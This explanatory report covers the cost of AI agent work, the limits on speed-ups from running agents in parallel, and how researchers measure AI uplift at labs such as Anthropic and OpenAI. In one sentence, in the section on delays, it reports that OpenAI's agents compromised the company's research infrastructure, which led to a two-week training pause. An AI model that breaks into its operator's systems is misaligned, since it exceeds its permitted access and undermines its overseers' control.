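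Agents also read far more than they write, and the bill includes what they read. Each time an agent takes a step, the model has to take in the instructions, files and earlier results again. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, report that at their research firm, SemiAnalysis, Claude Code takes in about 300 tokens for every token it produces. Most of the input is text the model has already processed, which the provider stores in a cache and bills at a tenth of the normal input price. For Claude Opus 4.7, the list prices per million tokens were $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. If 91% of the input comes from the cache, the average price of a million tokens in dollars is

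$$\frac{300 \times (0.91 \times 0.50 + 0.09 \times 5) + 25}{301} \approx 0.99,$$

which is the figure that Nishball and colleagues give.

Counting only output tokens, at $25 per million, captures just 8% of the bill. An hour's work that needs 100,000 output tokens would then seem to cost $2.50, when it costs about $30 with all its input. Applying the average price of $0.99 per million to output tokens alone underestimates the cost by much more. Anyone who gives a figure for tokens per human-hour therefore has to say which tokens it includes. The ratio of input to output tokens also varies between jobs. In METR's RE-Bench experiments, according to *Compute as People*, agents took in 29 million tokens and produced about 500,000 in an eight-hour run, a ratio of 58 to one. Each run cost about $123, while the human experts received about $1,855.

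Processing input also takes chip time. Even with 91% of its input cached, an agent at the SemiAnalysis ratio has to process 27 new input tokens for each token it writes. Chips process input more efficiently than output because they can handle input tokens in parallel, but an estimate of the number of workers that counts only output will be too high for agents like these.

Companies that find AI work cheap tend to buy a lot of it. Nishball and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, which costs about $5,000 at $0.99 per million tokens. The company spends about 30% as much on tokens as it pays its staff.

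A laboratory that uses its own model pays less than its customers do. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a LessWrong discussion that calculates token costs from hardware prices, gives a range of 11 to 17 cents. At 15 cents, work that costs a customer $10 costs Anthropic $1.50. But Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it gives up revenue when it uses chips for its own research. Counting that lost revenue, the same work could cost the company close to $10.

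### Falling prices and growing tasks

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen very quickly. *Compute as People* reports that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in less than two years, a 400-fold drop. The price of the best available model has not followed this trend. Anthropic cut its Opus price by two-thirds in November 2025, from $75 to $25 per million output tokens, and then announced its stronger Mythos model at $125. OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5 and charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra, released about a year later.

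Producing tokens has become much cheaper. Nishball and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB300 system produces about 17 times as many tokens per chip as an H100 with 8-bit arithmetic, and 32 times as many with 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. The newer chip costs about 70% more to own and run, so the cost per token falls to between a tenth and a nineteenth of the H100's. Customers may not get all of that saving. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting an H100 for a year rose 40% between October 2025 and May 2026.

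The cost of a task depends as much on the number of tokens used as on the price per token. A model with a higher price per token can cost less per task if it needs fewer attempts or less reasoning. SemiAnalysis argues that this cancels much of the fivefold price difference between Mythos and Opus. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, because of both lower prices and greater efficiency. At a fixed budget, a 40% cut means about 1.7 times as many worker-equivalents.

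These savings apply to tasks that earlier models could already do, not to tasks at the edge of a model's ability. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimates that the number of tokens a leading model generates per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years. He also calculated the cost per human-hour, which is the cost of attempting a task divided by the time it would take a person. He used a METR chart that shows how long a task each model can complete at each level of spending. At first, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of the task. Beyond a certain point, which Ord calls the sweet spot, more spending adds less and less, and eventually almost nothing. The cost per human-hour is lowest at that point.

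At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (o3), against $120 for a software engineer. At the limits of their ability they cost far more:

- Grok 4 rose from $0.40 to $13.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, nearly three times the engineer's rate, and failed half of them.

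So for GPT-5, a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much, $240 instead of $10. At $10 per million tokens, $120 per human-hour buys 12 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match only 200,000 people rather than 7 million. The higher estimate holds for hour-long tasks that are fairly easy for GPT-5.

Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models and that the true costs could be several times lower. Even at a fifth of the cost, the figure of 200,000 would rise only to a million. He has too few models to establish how costs change over time, and all of them are now old. The steep rise in cost near the limit of a model's ability is better supported, because it appears in each model's curve. A wrong price would shift the whole curve without changing its shape.

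### Scarce workers at first

The hardest tasks that AI can do may also be the most expensive. If the first systems to match top experts do so only by using a huge amount of computing on each task, there may be few of them. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* makes this argument against earlier forecasts, which assumed that the computers used to train such a system could immediately run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

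The essay illustrates this with a rough calculation for a single company. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled each year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose that the first expert-level AI costs ten times as much as a human expert on $300 an hour, and that it works four times as many hours a week. The number of human equivalents is then

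$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{300 \times 10} \times 4 = 20{,}000.$$

Spending has followed that path so far. Tripling twice gives $45 billion, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company will spend $50 billion in 2026. At $50 billion, the same calculation gives 7,600 human equivalents. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year, which would give about 6,000.

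These workers could also be slow. At $10 per million tokens, $3,000 buys 300 million tokens for each hour of human work, and a single instance generating 50 tokens a second would need 69 days to produce them. Keeping up with a person would take more than 1,600 instances running at once, which is possible only if the extra computing goes into separate attempts or separate parts of the problem.

How long the scarcity lasts depends on how fast costs fall. The essay estimates that a year and a half after GPT-4 was trained, GPT-4o mini was about as capable at a hundredth of the price, an improvement of roughly 20-fold a year. According to the essay, progress should be faster once AI helps with the research. If costs fell 50-fold a year, the AI would cost the same as a human expert after seven months, and the number of human equivalents would grow from 20,000 to a million after a year.

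A commenter on the essay argued that the scarcity would make little strategic difference if it lasted only three months. The essay's author thought three months or less plausible. At 50-fold a year, however, costs fall less than threefold in three months, so the scarcity would end that soon only if AI sped up research far more. The author still expected the scarcity to matter, because once expert-level AI becomes cheap, the money that used to buy it could buy AI well beyond any expert. A company would then have many expert-level systems and a few much better ones.

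A company might also run the expensive system sparingly. If a somewhat weaker model costs a thousandth as much, it may be better to give that model most of the work and save the expensive one for problems the weaker one can't solve. Another commenter doubted that "human equivalents" is a useful unit for systems that are far better than people at some things and worse at others. The author accepted this for earlier systems but argued that for an AI that beats experts at everything, the count is at least a lower bound.

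The measurements since then are mixed. Ord's curves show the rising cost that the argument depends on, and so does METR's finding that AI models lost their advantage over people on the NanoGPT speedrun once the budget passed a few thousand dollars. But in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the best experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost. That result shows that a model can overtake experts at one part of the work without first being expensive, though it doesn't rule out scarcity in harder research. For a new capability, the number of workers should be calculated from the tokens that capability requires, since an average over older and easier tasks could overstate it by a factor of 100 or more.

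## Working out how much parallel instances speed up a job

OpenAI's chips may be able to do the work of millions of people, but a project can use only as many instances as it has separate pieces of work. Work that can't be split up goes only as fast as one instance, or as whatever that instance is waiting for.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for machines with several processors. If $N$ workers can share a fraction $F$ of a job and the rest has to happen in order, the speed-up is

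$$S = \frac{1}{(1-F) + F/N}.$$

If a fraction $F$ of a job can be divided among parallel workers, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-F)$, however many workers there are. For example, a job that is 90% divisible can run at most ten times as fast.

Suppose one AI instance needs 100 hours for a job. It spends 10 hours waiting for replies from outside, 45 hours on steps that each need the result of the one before, and 45 hours on work that several copies could share. With $N$ copies, each $s$ times as fast as the original, the job takes

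$$T = 10 + \frac{45}{s} + \frac{45}{sN}\ \text{hours}.$$

| Arrangement | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 copies | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 copies | 55.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited copies | 55 | 1.8 |
| One copy, ten times faster | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 copies, each ten times faster | 14.5 | 6.9 |

Extra copies shorten only the last 45 hours, while a faster copy shortens all 90 hours of the AI's own work. Going from one copy to ten saves about 40 hours, and going from ten to 100 saves only four more. If all 90 hours go into generating tokens, a single copy in a fast mode that generates them 2.5 times faster would finish the job in 46 hours, sooner than 100 copies at normal speed. In the last row of the table, outside waiting takes up 69% of the time, so further improvements to the AI would save little time.

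The share of a job that can be split among instances often grows with the size of the job. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that spends 28 seconds interpreting a request and writing search queries, then 25.4 seconds scoring each research paper it finds. By the paper's estimates, five workers handle five papers in 53 seconds instead of 155, which is 2.9 times as fast. The same calculation for 25 papers makes five workers 4.3 times as fast as one.

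Most projects are more complicated than three blocks of time. Planners draw them as a network of steps and look for the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. In *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this path determines how long a group of agents takes, while the cost is the total for all of them. If one agent spends six hours on a database while another spends two on a web page, the job takes six hours and the customer pays for eight hours of work. Speeding up the second agent would not finish the job any sooner.

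### Losses from dividing the work

Amdahl's formula assumes that workers lose nothing by splitting a task. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds an efficiency factor $E$, so that $N$ agents count as only $NE$. If 100 agents are 30% efficient, the divisible part of the example takes an hour and a half instead of 27 minutes, a small difference in a job of more than 55 hours. The loss matters more when most of the work is divisible, and for a job that is 95% divisible, it reduces the speed-up from 16.8 to 12.2.

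This factor probably understates how much coordination slows a project, because some coordination can't be divided among the agents. A main agent has to write the assignments before the others start and combine their results after the last one finishes. If that takes five hours, the project takes five hours longer, however many agents there are.

*SquidAgent* (2026) proposes running agents in parallel only if the slowest worker's time, plus the time spent on re-exploration and alignment, is less than the time one agent would need. Re-exploration is several agents finding their way around the same material, and alignment is making their results agree. For example, four subtasks of one, one, one and three hours take a single agent six hours. Four agents need three hours plus, say, two for re-exploration and alignment, so they are only 1.2 times as fast.

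Economists who study research often combine such losses in one exponent, $\lambda$, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter. A group of $N$ researchers makes progress $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one researcher, so $\lambda = 1$ means no loss. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Toby Ord estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for large groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, 100 agents are 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours for the same work.

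The exponent suits a broad research programme in which there is always another problem to work on, but it can give impossible results for a single job with steps in a fixed order. At $\lambda = 0.5$, 100 copies would finish the 100-hour job in 10 hours, even though its dependent steps alone take 45. Applying Amdahl's law on top of an exponent fitted to whole projects would count the time lost to dependent steps twice, because the exponent already includes it.

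Estimates based on logs of agents working in parallel can miss these losses. To estimate the time saved, *SwarmBench* (2026) divides the total duration of all model and tool calls by the clock time. If three agents run the same ten-minute search at once, this ratio is 3, but one agent would have finished just as soon. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a similar measure and warns that redundant agents can inflate it. Its measure also ignores communication and differences in how long tools take. The safest comparison is with the time a single agent takes to do the same job.

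### Tests against a single agent

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, made that comparison for building whole programs. An agent worked either alone or with permission to launch up to 20 subagents, and hidden tests scored the finished program. GPT-5.6 Sol typically launched seven to ten. The NL2Repo benchmark gives the agent only a written specification, while ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program to imitate.

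| Benchmark and model | Minutes alone | Minutes with subagents | Cost with subagents, as a multiple | Score alone | Score with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 19 | 3.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 40 | 3.2 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 18 | 24 | 3.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 52 | 2.6 | 79.5 | 84.2 |

The largest time saving was 27%, on NL2Repo. Eight agents with no losses would save that much on a job only about 31% divisible. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel start passing early. After five minutes, the programs built with subagents passed 47% of the tests, while those built by a single agent passed 17%. ProgramBench tests the whole program, which doesn't work until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The main agent wrote that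 file later when it had subagents to manage.

The gains in score are small compared with chance variation, since two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. They also depend on extra spending. When GPT-5.6 Sol had spent $3 per task, the single agent's programs passed 68% of the tests, while those built with subagents still passed none.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, though part of the gain came from extra checking. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Telling a single agent to try out the original program first, with a sentence in its instructions, raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked its work for longer without being told to, subagents added only 2.8 points.

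Subagents were more likely to help in very long runs. Lyu and colleagues made agents keep working for hours on three hard tasks. On one, a tool for displaying the differences between files, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents reached a clearly higher score than the single agent at the same cost and in less than half the time. On another, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents ended with a lower score than the single agent.

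*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of work, running 260 combinations of model, task and team structure under equal computing budgets. It measured quality instead of time. Equal budgets matter because a team can do better simply by using more computation. Lyu and colleagues note Anthropic's finding that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in its multi-agent research system's performance.

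On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent could examine regulatory filings while others followed different leads. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, then used much of its budget on messages about this work.

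Teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents on software repairs. More generally, adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than 45% of tasks. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because their single agents scored well above 45% and subagents brought no advantage at equal cost. But Kim and colleagues' model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so 45% is at best a rough threshold.

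Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Coordination overhead was 58% for independent agents, 285% with a central coordinator, and 515% when the agents also talked to each other.

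Adding even a second agent can lower the success rate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, each adding one feature to the same software, with one agent adding both. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The paired agents could message each other, but they left questions unanswered, didn't do what they had said they would, and overwrote each other's code. The test was designed to be hard, and the two features usually required changes to the same code.

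Results from those models may not apply to newer ones. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, has said that earlier reasoning models learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

Even so, the returns seem to diminish quickly. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from 1 agent to 10 brought the largest gain. Within two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had taken a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that OpenAI hadn't checked because such runs are expensive. He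 gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam concludes from such results that extra agents mostly increase speed and do much less to help AI solve harder problems. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found some evidence against this view. On some tasks, teams beat single agents that had plenty of time and computing, and only a team could finish one of them. But the researchers tested only a few examples, and diminishing returns matter for estimating speed whether or not Naam is right.

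### Sixteen agents build a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes a much larger job. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the instances took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler, 100,000 lines long, could compile Linux.

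At first the work divided easily because the compiler was failing many separate tests, and each agent claimed a different one by creating a file that marked it as taken. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was in effect one huge test, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. They made no more progress than one agent would have.

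Carlini solved this by making the task divisible. He used GCC, an established compiler, for a random selection of most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve the files that Claude's compiler had handled, so agents could look for different bugs in different files. The divisible share $F$ of a job therefore depends partly on how someone organises it, and here a person had to think of the reorganisation.

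We can't calculate a speed-up ratio from the project, because nobody timed a single agent or a human team on it. The $20,000 leaves out Carlini's own time, most of which went into the tests and the working environment. The compiler has serious limitations. For example, the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

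Running time is only loosely related to finished work, as the token counts show. If all 16 agents ran for the full two weeks, each wrote only about seven tokens a second on average, far below the usual speed of a single instance. The rest of the time presumably went into reading, running tests and waiting. At about ten tokens per line, the final code comes to a million tokens, less than 1% of what the agents wrote.

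### Waiting for experiments, chips and people

Research adds delays that more agents can't remove. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 chips can run ten experiments a day if each experiment needs 100 chips for a day. Five agents that each design and analyse two experiments a day would keep the chips busy. With 100 agents, the laboratory would still complete ten experiments a day, and the queue would grow. If the agents ran on the same chips, fewer would be left for experiments.

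Choosing experiments better can help even when adding agents can't. In TasteVal, experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to get the same result. If agents had that advantage here, those ten experiments would be worth 23 chosen by experts. According to Understanding AI, Brown doesn't expect AI research to speed up 100-fold any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

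People can also be the bottleneck. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes on each result and a researcher takes 10 minutes to check it. The researcher can check six results an hour, which is enough to keep five agents busy. A sixth agent would only lengthen the queue. If the agents became ten times faster, the researcher would still check only six results an hour, and two agents would be more than enough to keep the researcher busy.

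Some delays are deliberate. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Extra agents could have shortened the pause only by helping to build the safeguards.

### OpenAI's agents and the meaning of an agent-workday

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Because usage varied so widely, a few heavy users probably account for much of the agent work.

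By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and more than a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's September count uses each day's peak and includes subagents that other agents started, so a researcher counted as running at least four may run fewer for most of the day.

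According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of total running time across all agents. That could be one agent running for just over a day or 25 agents each running for about an hour.

Converting running time into human working time requires knowing how fast the agents work while they are running and how much of that time leads to work people accept. If agents work five times as fast as a person and half of their running time leads to accepted work, 24.8 hours of running time replace 62 hours of human work, or nearly eight days. If waiting slows them to human speed and only a fifth of the time leads to accepted work, they replace about five hours. The same 3.1 agent-workdays could therefore replace much more or much less than three days of human work, even before subtracting the time people spend directing the agents.

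That time can be considerable. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% and 13% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Work that looks complete can still need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

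Agents reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. Naam calculates from the companies' internal data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible requests.

Use of agents has grown much faster than research could plausibly have done. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median number of tokens its research staff generated rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Even running time and spending don't rise together. Between mid-August and October, agent-workdays per researcher rose from 3.1 to 5.7, or 1.8-fold, while the median researcher's daily spending rose about fourfold to $2,400. (The first figure is an average and the second a median, so they needn't match exactly.)

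The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had also grown considerably, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

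## Measuring how much AI speeds up people and organisations

A company can count agent-workdays from its logs, but to measure uplift it has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same people had done the same work without AI. Researchers estimate this counterfactual in four main ways. For Anthropic in 2026, their estimates of uplift range from about 2 to 12.

| Method | What researchers compare | Advantage | Weakness |
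|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Time spent on tasks that chance assigned to AI or to no AI | Separates the effect of AI from other causes | Misses work that people refuse to do without AI |
| Self-report | People's work now and their guess at what they would have done without AI | Cheap, and covers any kind of work | People misjudge their own speed |
| Output count | Lines of code or numbers of experiments, before and after AI | Relies on records instead of memory | Gives trivial work full credit |
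| Pace of results | An organisation's rate of progress, before and after AI | Includes every bottleneck | Can't separate AI from other causes without further evidence |

### Randomised trials

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers list tasks on open-source software they already worked on, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. This kept the developers from saving the easy tasks for AI, so any consistent difference in time was probably due to the tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The 19% figure is now out of date as a measurement of AI, but the study is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

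In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial, which had started in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and included 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 from a wider range of projects.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
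| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also doesn't trust these results, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

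Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and the other five to nine hours each. All ten tasks take 100 hours without AI and 55 with it, a speed-up of 1.8. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI speeds up least, the trial will compare 50 hours with 45 and measure a speed-up of 1.1.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more likely to decline. Time had also become harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent needs an hour for a task and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on another job, the task could be recorded as taking an hour of elapsed time or ten minutes of the developer's time.

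METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial shows, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much. Shorter trials at higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Assigning each developer, instead of each task, to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop developers from holding back tasks, but it would put off even more of the keenest AI users and make a real effect harder to detect.

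### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, since respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked about the *value* of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording. One version asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them.

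The speed-up from AI can differ from the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose that in a 40-hour week with AI, a researcher finishes experiments that would have taken 60 hours without it, and also builds dashboards that would have taken another 60. That is 120 hours of work in 40, a speed-up of 3. If an hour of dashboard-building is worth a tenth as much as an hour of experiments, the week's output is worth 66 hours of experiments, and value rises by a factor of 1.65. The factor of 3 is accurate for the tasks the researcher did, but it overstates how much the project gained, because the researcher would never have spent 60 hours on those dashboards without AI.

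METR had several reasons to suspect that even the value figures were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

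The same respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The trend may be more reliable than the individual estimates if people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, but nobody has shown that they do.

Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If output were proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% of the team would do as much with agents as the whole team without them, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. This is still an opinion about an imagined situation, but people may think more carefully about losing colleagues than about estimating a multiplier.

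Companies have sometimes relied on much smaller surveys. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said the report's survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, as they may judge a team's output more soberly than its members do.

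### From eight times the code to twice the research

The amount of code engineers produce is easier to measure than its value. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged (added to the shared version of a program) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much of an overstatement it is. He wanted to estimate the researcher uplift, the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up at everything to get the same benefit. His basic argument has three steps.

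1. Divide a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. Let $\beta$ be the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the answers he got when he asked around.
2. Assume that the two kinds of work combine according to a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function. If $C$ is the amount of code and $O$ the amount of everything else, research output is $Y = C^{\beta} \times O^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta$ at one half, doubling the code raises output by 41%.
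3. Assume that AI does nothing for the other work, so $O$ stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of

$$U = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83.$$

The formula in the second step makes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. Extra code is of little use without more thinking when $\sigma$ is low, but can largely replace thinking when $\sigma$ is high. Kwa recalculated the uplift for a range of values, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

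| $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They can then produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding more than 20 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. For values of $\sigma$ near 1, the change in uplift is approximately

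$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[-\ln M + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln M)^2\right](\sigma - 1),$$

where $M$ is the increase in code. The bracket is zero when $M = e^2$, or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that, so $\sigma$ matters much less than it would for, say, a 50-fold increase.

However, the result depends heavily on $\beta$, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. For the same eightfold increase, the basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift is below 2 for any share under a third. Kwa says that a fuller analysis should vary $\beta$.

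The calculation also treats a line of code written now as equal to a line written before AI, which is doubtful, partly because AI probably helps most with low-stakes code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for unimportant code, so if AI makes unimportant code 27 times faster to write, it makes important code three times faster. This assumption lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

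AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. But he doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters.

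People may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa thinks these effects are unlikely to bring the uplift below 2, especially since AI must also help with some of the other work. His central estimate is about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The basic formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. He also questions which employees the eightfold figure describes. It is an average over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so a few very heavy users could account for much of it.

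Both Rush's numbers and the ones that keep the uplift above 2 are guesses. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how many lines its AI uses for jobs that people used to do by hand.

Even a reliable figure for researcher uplift would not be the speed-up of the whole company, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed and the 0.45 power of computing. With computing held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research

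$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as fast. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall progress, even though Kwa's estimate for the researchers themselves is above 2.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then asked how much of any change was due to AI, rather than building up an estimate from individual researchers.

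The work ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what Anthropic shared:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency
- headcounts and code counts
- internal surveys of uplift
- about 15 interviews with key staff

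Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data that it considered too sensitive.

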